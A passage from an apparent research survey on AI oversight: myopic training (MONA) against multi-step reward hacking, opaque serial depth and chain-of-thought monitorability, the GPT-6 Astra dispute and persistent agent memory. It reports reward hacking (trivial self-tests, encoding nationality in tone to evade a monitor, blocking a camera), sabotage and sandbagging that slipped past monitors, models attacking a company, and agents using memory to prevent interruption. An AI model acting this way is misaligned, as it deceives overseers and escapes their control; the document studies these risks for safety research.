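Even a practical version would perform less well. The operator has to reward an answer before anyone can try it outside, so the agent has an incentive to be convincing, but to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. If an answer turns out to be faulty, Cohen and colleagues suggest sending in better-informed operators, and they say that developers could tinker with the system until it works. But developers who kept changing the agent until its advice worked well in the world would be selecting on the outside events that the sealed room keeps out of its reward, which would extend the selection horizon beyond the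 episode. The proof is about one fixed algorithm and does not cover this process.

### An overseer's forecast in place of future reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method that works with ordinary language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Standard reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it for the rest of the episode. MONA credits it only with

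$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action led to. An agent can then learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this training gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. They focus on multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy of at least two steps. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

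In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it had never seen.

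In the second setting, the model wrote a summary of each loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers generated data in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The model trained with MONA scored about that. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher without alerting the monitor, because it learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone and to reject them based on that tone.

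The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses training records released by Farquhar and colleagues to calculate how often each agent did this. The agent with ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA never hacked it and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. MONA also corrected an agent that started out always blocking the camera, which suggests that it removes the incentive to block the camera and doesn't just keep agents from discovering the trick.

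#### When approval depends on results

These results depend on how the overseer judges the future. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run, in which a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made a decision. The reward for that decision was used as the approval. The reward horizon was still one step, but the model soon learned to signal nationality through its tone, because this led the frozen copy to the profitable decision. Approval based on results can therefore reward a model for later outcomes even when the reward horizon is a single step.

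Good approval that doesn't depend on results is hard to build. Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with classifiers that had learned to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that can do very little has few chances to hack, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

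#### What MONA costs

Farquhar and colleagues show that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the expert's expected future reward. But it improves on the expert's judgement by only one step at a time. For example, AlphaGo's "Move 37" in a 2016 match looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would probably not have found it, because no human overseer would have approved it. In January 2025 they considered the method unnecessary for systems at the time and presented it as preparation for much stronger ones.

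A developer can recover some performance by counting reward over a few steps instead of one. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon helped when the approval was noisy, but it also made hacking more common. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, longer horizons became safe. In practice, nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest hack will take, and it may take only one. The coding model could have cheated within a single step by writing code that recognized each test and returned the stored answer, which MONA does not prevent.

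Shortening the reward horizon can sometimes increase long-term reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the best choice for one step happens to lead to better rewards later. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could complete the first half of a hack by chance and then find the second half within its horizon. They think this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, but the possibility prevents them from proving that MONA rules out such hacks.

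### Memory, selection and aims under a short reward

The table sets out the horizons in these cases.

| Case | Reward horizon | State horizon | Selection horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with population-based training | One step | One step, held in the environment | Repeated selection throughout training |
| BoMAI | One episode | All episodes so far | Not covered by the proof |
| MONA, tests and code | One step | Both steps of the task | Not restricted |

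A one-step reward does not prevent inner learning. In Kirsch and colleagues' image tasks, each prediction had its own loss and affected no later image, yet the transformers learned from up to 99 earlier examples. A one-step reward does remove the incentive to give up reward for information, since one step is always below the break-even lifetime. The overseer's approval in MONA can restore that incentive. In Lange and Sprekeler's task, training will produce an agent that explores if the overseer's approval of the first risky pull outweighs the pull's expected loss. The overseer then decides what is worth finding out, but whatever the agent learns stays in its state for as long as that state lasts.

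Many deployed chatbots already combine a short reward horizon with a longer state horizon. *MONA three month later*, an update on the method, notes that ordinary training on human ratings is also myopic, since people typically rate single replies. It describes this as safer than training on the outcome of a whole conversation.

A model's aims may also extend beyond the period its reward covers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, discusses models that pursue whatever training has favoured. It suggests that a model seeking reward for a single action might be less likely to try to take over than one seeking reward over a whole episode, and just as useful in typical cases. This supports keeping the reward horizon short. However, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that a more ambitious goal might need to arise only once, and lists persistent memory,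 shared context and online learning among the ways it could arise. OpenAI points out that a model may seek a grader's approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Such a model would do well on every one-step reward, so its scores would not show how far ahead it was planning.

Selection is the hardest of these to limit to the short term, because developers want models that are useful over weeks and compare them on that basis. How much this matters depends on how often they select. Picking the best of eight finished models once applies three bits of selection by Hubinger and colleagues' measure, in which one bit halves the set of candidates. That is very little compared with the training that produced the models. Population-based training selects every few steps and copies the winners' weights, so small advantages accumulate. A developer who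 relies on a short reward horizon would therefore face more risk from automatic selection during training than from one choice between finished models.

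## Capping hidden computation: serial depth and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

A short reward horizon reduces what a network can gain by planning ahead, whereas a limit on hidden computation is meant to make the network do any long planning in writing. Many language models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary words, before they answer. Developers check it for signs of misbehaviour, usually with another model's help. The check is more useful if the model can't do the same reasoning silently, which depends on how many operations it can perform in sequence before it has to write something down.

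### Why long reasoning passes through text

A transformer writes one token at a time. To produce each token, it passes information up through its layers, and at every layer attention can bring in what the network computed for earlier tokens at the same level. Information from a higher layer can reach a lower one only through the tokens the network writes, which become part of its input. In a network with 26 layers, a chain of hidden computation can therefore pass through at most 26 layers, however long the text is. A calculation that needs more has to write out intermediate results.

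Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, based a safety argument on this. If a model has to write out its reasoning to do hard tasks, people can check that reasoning for intent to misbehave. They called this opportunity fragile and recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect it. The argument covers only tasks that need a long chain of steps, since a model can do an easy task, harmful or not, without writing out any reasoning.

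### Counting the longest hidden path

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a number. Counting layers would not do, because designs differ in how much work a layer contains. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations instead. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Anything off that path can run at the same time and adds nothing. The depth of a network $f_\theta$ is then

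$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\text{Length}(P)$$

where $C$ is any circuit that computes the same function as the network and $P$ is a path through it. The size of $C$ may grow only as a fixed power of the number of weights. Without this condition, a gigantic lookup table of inputs and answers would make every network look shallow. Opaque serial depth is the largest such depth between one point that people can read, such as a token, and the next.

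Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding four numbers takes two operations in a row, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums are added together. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ operations in a row, rounded up.

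| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers to eight neurons adds one operation to each sum and raises the total only to 11, while adding a third hidden layer of four neurons instead would raise it to 13. A cap on depth therefore barely restricts how much width a developer can add.

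Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked through the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For the smallest, with $T$ tokens of context, the depth is at most

$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

| Model | Layers | Depth at the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the serial depth. The depth figures are upper bounds, because nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest equivalent circuit. They also describe a model's capacity for hidden reasoning, and a model may use little of that capacity.

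The researchers released a program that calculates serial depth in seconds, with results about 28% higher than the figures they worked out by hand. It gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token. They take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts designs are shallower. The comparison is rough because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and a context of only 512 tokens.

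### Designs that deepen the hidden path

The main use of the measure is to compare architectures. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the width, $T$ is the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of reasoning steps before the answer.

| Design | Hidden depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Continuous latent reasoning | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |

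In a recurrent network, a hidden path can go up a layer or across to the next token. With 26 layers and 32,768 tokens, the path can run for 32,793 steps without passing through a word. In continuous latent reasoning, which Meta's COCONUT uses, the network feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. A thousand such steps in a model as deep as Gemma 3 1B would make a hidden path of about 4.5 million operations. An unreadable memory that lasts from one session to the next removes any limit on the path's length.

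The figure for recurrent networks is a worst case. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* points out that although Mamba normally runs one step at a time, a parallel circuit can do the same computation with only a logarithmic increase in depth. The definition uses the shallowest circuit, so Mamba counts as only moderately deeper than a transformer. An LSTM generally has no such shortcut, because its gates depend on its previous state.

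### Which plans need depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues support the link between depth and planning with a result about Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning under chance. An agent is in one of several states. Each action brings a reward and leads to other states with known probabilities, and the problem is to find the best action in every state. The usual method works backwards from the end. If $V_k(s)$ is the most that the agent can expect to earn from state $s$ with $k$ steps left, then

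$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ and $p$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$. A parallel computer can update all the states at once, but each update needs the results of the one before. On a 9-by-9 grid with five actions, one update takes 12 operations in a row: a multiplication, seven additions to combine the 81 possible next squares, an addition for the reward, and three comparisons to pick the best action. Looking 20 steps ahead takes 240.

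Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this kind of planning is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and P-complete problems are the hardest in the class to speed up by working in parallel. NC is the class of problems that circuits of moderate size can solve with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. If planning were in NC, everything in P would be too. The claim that shallow circuits cannot do general planning therefore depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NC, which was unproved when Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in March 2026. They refer only to "widely believed conjectures" and do not name it.

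Even if the conjecture is true, it gives less assurance than it seems to. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that parallel computers can solve these problems quickly when every action has a certain outcome, so the difficulty comes from uncertain outcomes. The conjecture also concerns how depth must grow as problems get bigger, and a particular network's fixed depth may be enough for the problems it meets. At 12 operations per update, a circuit of depth 4,490 is deep enough to look 374 steps ahead on the grid. A trained network would surely manage far fewer, because its layers repeat a fixed pattern of operations that does not match this calculation, but the theory does not rule out 374.

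*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a similar objection from the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. Irving had been asking specialists in circuit complexity about such arguments, and so far they agreed that a bound on depth helps much only if it is very low. The case for a cap on today's models must therefore rest mostly on measurements of what they can do without writing out their reasoning.

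### A version to settle before training

This measure depends on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from its chain of thought, or asking what training rewarded the text for. They think current chains of thought pass, but warn that much heavier reinforcement learning could make them harder to read. If a model's tokens stopped counting as readable, its hidden path would become as long as its entire chain of thought, and the developer could find this out only after paying for the training.

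Redwood Research's version avoids the problem by looking at how a token got its meaning. A token counts as a bottleneck if it meets three conditions. The model must have first learned it by imitating text or other material that people understand. Nobody may have since added new symbols to the vocabulary or trained the model to use the old ones as a code for something else, such as its own activations. Training must also not send gradients back through the tokens, because this would tune them directly as messages from one pass of the network to the next. A reviewer can check all this from the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer intends to run the model.

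The measure leaves out some of what people care about. For example, the depth does not change if ordinary reinforcement learning garbles the chain of thought. Redwood Research accepts this limitation because it wants a rule that developers can apply before they decide what to train, and it proposes tracking readability separately. The two versions also differ on a method that feeds the model a blend of several possible tokens instead of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blend as readable, but Redwood Research does not.

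Numbers from different methods of counting do not mix. Redwood Research allows a wider range of single operations, and estimates the depth of a standard transformer as roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17\big)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives about 2,000 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure. The difference matters for any fixed limit. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, once proposed that a model relies mainly on text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 operations. Roger put GPT-3 at about 400 operations per pass, so it could repeat its whole computation 250 times before reaching the limit. By Redwood Research's formula, GPT-3, with 96 layers of width 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, has a depth of about 8,000 and would reach the same limit after 12 repetitions.

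Redwood Research found no open model that reasons in words with a serial depth above 17,000, by its own count, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Depth has hardly risen in recent years because developers have increased reasoning by lengthening chains of thought. A switch to latent reasoning would therefore be obvious from a model's depth. The measure can mislead about smaller changes. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, a high depth because of some long but computationally trivial sequences of operations, which Redwood Research calls a flaw in the definition.

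Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, published on 10 September 2026, asks AI companies to report the spread of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. This would include internal prototypes, since a company can abandon a design more easily before scaling it up. An outside evaluator would verify the figures, and could do so without seeing the architecture by interviewing employees who are free to report a false statement. Companies would preferably give depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method. They would also publish the evidence they would need before using a design that allows much more hidden reasoning.

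### The dispute over Astra

The proposal followed a public argument over this kind of number. On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, with a technique called recurrent depth. A network that uses it, also called a looped transformer, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once, with half the weights. The report, which relied on an anonymous source, also said that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought readable.

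Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". "Neuralese" is researchers' word for reasoning that people cannot read. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, collected other reactions. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought had been one of the few ways to reconstruct what happened. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and go further.

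Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He said that confused reporting risked a race toward models that nobody can monitor. He did not deny the use of loops, and he conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Korbak and colleagues, who included Pachocki, had asked developers in their paper to report on this very property.

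The reply addresses the worst fear, because a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 would perform far fewer than the millions of hidden operations that latent reasoning would allow. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from this limit that Astra runs its loop three or four times, and calls the figure reassuring. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so nobody outside the company can convert the multiple into an actual depth or check how OpenAI counted.

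Greenblatt also objected that the statement is consistent with OpenAI keeping the number of loops low for now and being able to raise it later. Making an ordinary transformer deeper means training a bigger network, whereas a looped one might need only a few more loops and a little extra training. It is uncertain how far the number can be raised. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, used 32 loops on average in training and up to 64 in tests, but other looped networks got worse beyond the number of loops they had trained with. The largest published looped network, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and uses only two loops. Its developers present it as overcoming a long-standing finding that, for the same amount of computation, extra parameters help more than extra loops. This survey of the literature deserves some caution because the post's writer got it by asking an AI model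 for a summary. If a few loops remain the efficient choice, the ability to add more matters much less than Greenblatt feared.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. A cap on depth that only one company observes would lower the performance of that company's models without changing much else.

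### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what its chain of thought contained and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, monitors missed some sabotage and some deliberate underperformance in tests. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall.

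OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the measurement most directly relevant to depth, made by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave models competition mathematics problems and required an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. It then estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. The time horizon was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour.

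A difference in depth "within a factor of two" may not be small. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites earlier experiments on open models in which those with 1.3 times as many layers had time horizons twice as long. At that rate, doubling the depth would make the time horizon about six times as long, and Astra's gain over Sol would need about 2.3 times the depth. This calculation is only suggestive, because the open models differed in more than depth, repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, whereas the institute compared it with Sol. Joey Yudelson's rough estimate is much less alarming for the ability that matters most here, getting past a monitor. In one set of tests, doubling that ability would take six to eight times as many layers.

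Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher at the time and the first author of the 2025 paper, attributed the drop in monitorability to the models' greater intelligence, not their architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence fits with greater depth contributing significantly.

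OpenAI's later research supports part of each view. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November with Pachocki among its authors, examined two proxies for monitorability, which were how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it can control the content of one. Lower perplexity before fine-tuning, meaning better prediction of text, improved reasoning without written steps, as did some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In December, draganover (2026) gathered further evidence of the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and called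 on all the leading developers to publish their figures.

The perplexity result complicates any plan to cap depth. Two networks of the same depth can differ greatly in how much reasoning they can do without writing it out, because better training lets a network make better use of the same number of steps. There is probably plenty of room for such improvement, given how few lookups Claude Opus 4.5 could follow without writing them out. Holding depth at GPT-4's level would therefore slow the growth of hidden reasoning but not stop it.

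One of OpenAI's own tests suggests that a limit still holds for long calculations. The company gave Astra hidden mathematical side tasks during programming work, choosing problems that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that read everything detected this every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't do reasoning complex enough to need a chain of thought without its monitors detecting it. Korbak and colleagues' argument predicts this behaviour. However, the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a monitor would not usually have such specific instructions for real misbehaviour.

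### Learning under a depth cap

A network that learns within a task has to gather evidence, draw a conclusion and act on it. Only acting is likely to need a long chain of steps. Attention gathers evidence in parallel, so when the context of Gemma 3 1B grows 32-fold, from 1,024 tokens to 32,768, the bound on its serial depth rises by less than 1%, from 4,450 to 4,490. Drawing a conclusion can also be shallow, since one attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples.

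A cap on serial depth low enough to stop networks from learning internally would also rule out every useful language model, because very shallow networks have learned to learn in experiments. Gibson and colleagues' transition-counting transformer had only two layers. By Redwood Research's formula, a two-layer transformer of width 64 with a context of 256 tokens has a depth of 98, about a twentieth of Gemma 3 1B's depth and less than a hundredth of the deepest open models' 17,000.

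A realistic cap would restrict some designs more than others, largely regardless of how well they learn.

| How the network keeps what it has learned | Hidden path as the episode gets longer |
|---|---|
| A transformer rereads its past attempts at every step | Grows with the logarithm of the length |
| An LSTM carries a state from step to step | Grows in proportion to the number of steps |
| An agent updates some of its own parameters during the episode | Grows with the number of updates |
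| A language model writes notes in ordinary words | Hardly grows |

On a bandit with 100 pulls, the LSTM of Wang and colleagues updates its state 100 times in a row, so information from the first pull can go through 100 rounds of hidden processing before the last one. A transformer can add up the same 100 rewards in seven serial operations, because it adds them in pairs. Both can find the better arm, but a strict cap on serial depth would forbid the LSTM and allow the transformer. The cap would also count against agents like METTA, which adjusts a small model inside itself at every step. Redwood Research singles out such methods when outer training has shaped the updates, because training then rewards the network for storing unreadable results in its weights and using them later. A developer could comply with the cap by switching to attention over a long context and keep most of the learning.

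The cap does more to restrict what an agent can do with its knowledge. An agent that has learned which message tends to come before an interruption need not mention this in its chain of thought. But if preventing the interruption takes a long plan in which each step depends on the result of the last, an agent with little hidden depth will have to work out much of the plan in writing, where a monitor could see it. An agent that can prevent the interruption with one simple action need not write anything about it.

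The same holds for mesa-optimizers. A search that improves one plan over many rounds needs serial depth, so a cap on depth limits how many rounds it can run between tokens. A search that compares many candidate plans at once and picks the best needs much less depth, since finding the highest of a thousand scores takes only ten sequential steps. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer covers both kinds of search.

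## Memory kept between sessions and outside the network

A limit on depth, context or state applies to a network, but most agents in use consist of a network and the software around it. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues mentioned a network that could store state from one episode to the next as an extreme case of statefulness. They wrote that it could do more long-term learning, but that such an architecture was "currently completely hypothetical". In 2022, Laskin and colleagues' transformers kept several episodes in their context. By 2026, developers could use a few lines of code to give a commercial language model a memory that lasts until someone deletes it.

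In most of these products, the network itself stores nothing between sessions. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory systems, calls language models "natively stateless" because nothing carries over from one run to the next unless it comes in through the input. External memory is information that other software stores and puts into the context when the model needs it. The agent as a whole can therefore remember more and more even when a limit on the context works as designed.

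The external memory may not have to be large. In Dark Key-to-Door, an agent with a context of 20 steps forgets where it found the key before it can use the information in the next episode. But there are only 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, so a 13-bit note can record both. Laskin and colleagues' small transformers were not trained to write or read notes, but language models can do both.

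### Notes that an agent writes for later

Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the company's model, Claude, keep files between sessions. At the start of a session, Anthropic's interface adds an instruction for Claude to check its memory directory first. Claude requests a list of the files and then the relevant ones, and their text enters the context like any other input. As it works, Claude can create, edit, rename and delete files. The developer's application carries out each request on storage the developer controls. The files remain available in the next session, which starts with an empty context.

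The added instruction also includes a warning that Claude's context "might be reset at any moment" and that Claude may lose any progress it has not written down. For long programming projects, Anthropic recommends that the agent set up a progress log and a list of features in the first session, then read these files at the start of each later session and update them before the session ends.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, keeps notes between sessions without manual setup. According to *Claude Code Now Remembers What It Learns Across Sessions* (Engineer's Codex), it saves build commands, debugging patterns and preferences in a folder for each project, and loads the first 200 lines of an index file into every new session. One line in that file would be enough to record which message tends to come before an interruption.

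Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that many agents can use at once, so one agent can pass on what it has learned to others. Developers can read and export the files, see which agent and session each memory came from, return to an earlier version, and remove content from the history.

These notes persist across sessions until the files are deleted. If agents share a store, resetting one agent is not enough to remove the notes. An agent may also have left information in places people don't think of as its memory, such as an email or a comment in a program. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the agent had no memory, but the environment kept its previous action, which affected its next reward.

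### Improvement from one attempt to the next

Anthropic tested the memory tool on an internal set of complex search tasks. Agents that used the tool together with context editing, which clears old material from the context, performed 39% better than the baseline. Context editing alone improved performance by 29%. If both gains are relative to the same baseline, adding the memory tool improved performance by about a further 8%. These results show that memory helped with long tasks, but they don't show whether agents did better on a second attempt than on the first.

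Reflexion, a method from 2023, provides that evidence. Liang and colleagues describe it as replacing weight updates with feedback in words. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which the system adds to the context for the next attempt. Noah Shinn and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere else. The agent could make up to 12 attempts at each of 134 tasks. Its weights stayed fixed, and its memory held at most its last three accounts.

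The agent with these notes eventually completed 130 of the tasks. A second agent could retry the tasks just as often but wrote no accounts of its failures. It also improved at first, since some attempts succeed by luck, but it stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points behind. The notes therefore produced inner learning that retrying alone did not. Because the agent kept returning to the same tasks, this result does not show that its notes would have helped with new ones. Liang and colleagues mention two later systems that aim to help with new tasks. ExpeL extracts general lessons from a set of training tasks, and ReasoningBank draws strategies from both successes and failures.

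The small size of the memory is the most discouraging detail for a developer who wants to prevent inner learning. Three short pieces of text were enough, and they would fit into almost any context large enough for a language model to do useful work.

### Summaries that replace a full context

A long task can fill the context within a single session. Compaction replaces earlier material with something shorter, much as Recurrent Algorithm Distillation compresses old steps into memory tokens. In OpenAI's version, the developer sets a threshold, such as 200,000 tokens. When a conversation crosses it, OpenAI's server stores the important state and reasoning in an encrypted item, removes older material from the context, and lets the model continue. The developer includes this item in the next request and can drop everything before it. The server can repeat this each time the context fills up, so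 the context length no longer limits how long an episode can last.

*Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a description of one form of compaction that keeps the user's messages word for word and replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with a single encrypted item. A developer who saved the original messages and results can still see the evidence the agent had, but cannot tell which parts the item preserved.

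OpenAI describes the item as opaque and "not intended to be human-interpretable". Encryption stops the developer from reading it, but OpenAI may be able to. The company's instructions also call the item a summary that the model produces, which suggests that it contains text. However, the forum description mentions the model's "latent understanding", which might mean activations instead. The difference matters for monitoring because OpenAI could check a text summary in the same way as a chain of thought.

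A developer can erase this memory by starting a new conversation without the encrypted item, but nobody can remove a single fact from the item without the key. With a text file, a developer can delete just the line about interruptions.

### Layers that learn as they read

Notes and summaries do not change the network's weights. A third kind of memory consists of weights that change while the network processes its input. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a linear attention layer can imitate a step of gradient descent without explicitly storing the weights that the step adjusts. A test-time training layer, a design from 2024, stores such weights explicitly. Its state is a small model inside the network, which it trains a little on every token.

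In the simplest version, the layer turns each token into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the small model is a matrix $W$ that should return the value when given the key. The update is

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta\,\big(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t\big)\,k_t^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the bracket is the error that the old matrix makes on the new pair. Suppose that keys and values are single numbers, $W$ starts at 0, and $\eta = 0.5$. If the pair with key 1 and value 4 occurs three times, $W$ becomes 2, then 3, then 3.5, approaching the correct answer of 4. A memory that added half the value each time, without subtracting what it already predicted, would go from 2 to 4 to 6.

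Ordinary outer training sets the starting value of $W$ and how tokens become keys and values, so it shapes a learning rule. Only $W$ changes when the rule runs.

Titans, a design by Google researchers, uses a small neural network in place of the matrix. The network changes more when an input is surprising and gradually forgets old inputs. MesaNet, which von Oswald and colleagues published in 2025, calculates the matrix that best fits all the pairs so far, with less weight on older ones, rather than taking a single gradient step for each token. This takes more computation. METTA's within-episode memory works on the same principle as MesaNet.

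Nobody can read what such a layer has learned by looking at its numbers. Restoring the layer's starting values erases what it has learned, and systems normally do this before each new sequence. The learning lasts longer only if the system saves the changed values. Removing a single item from the layer is harder than deleting one from a text file, because the same numbers store many associations.

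Some designs deliberately keep unreadable memory for longer. METTA, for example, keeps summary vectors from past episodes. Liang and colleagues describe MemoryLLM, which has a fixed-size memory pool inside the model and balances new knowledge against old.

| Memory | What persists | Who can read it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Files that the agent wrote | Anyone with access to the storage | Deleting the files and any copies |
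| Encrypted summary | One item that stands for earlier work | Not the developer, but possibly the company that runs the model | Leaving the item out of later requests |
| Layer that learns during use | The changed values of a small inner model | Nobody directly | Restoring the starting values |
| Stored vectors | Numbers from past episodes or texts | Nobody directly | Clearing the store |

### Who controls what the agent remembers

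When GPT-3 was found to learn from examples in 2020, it was unclear whether its lack of a recurrent memory mattered for safety. In principle, a recurrent state contains only information already in the history of inputs, so a large enough transformer that reads the whole history can recompute whatever the state would hold. In practice, the model has little control over a text history, because users and other programs supply much of it and the model cannot change what is already there. A recurrent memory is inside the network, and outer training can shape it to store whatever improves the network's score.

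A model whose only memory is a fully visible history cannot keep a random secret from its overseers. Suppose an agent has to choose a random number, publish a scrambled version that is practically impossible to unscramble, and reveal the original later. A recurrent network with a source of random bits can do this by keeping the number in its state, but a transformer whose only memory is the published text would have to undo the scrambling. The transformer can succeed if the random bits are also part of its input, but then anyone who reads the full input can see them.

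Agents that write notes do not fit this division between outside and inside. Their memory is text, but they choose what to write and can later change or delete it. An agent with a private file could store the random number there. Even GPT-3 controlled part of its history, since each word it wrote became part of its next input. Control is separate from readability, since an agent can control a note that is fully readable, and a developer can have complete power to discard an encrypted summary without being able to read it.

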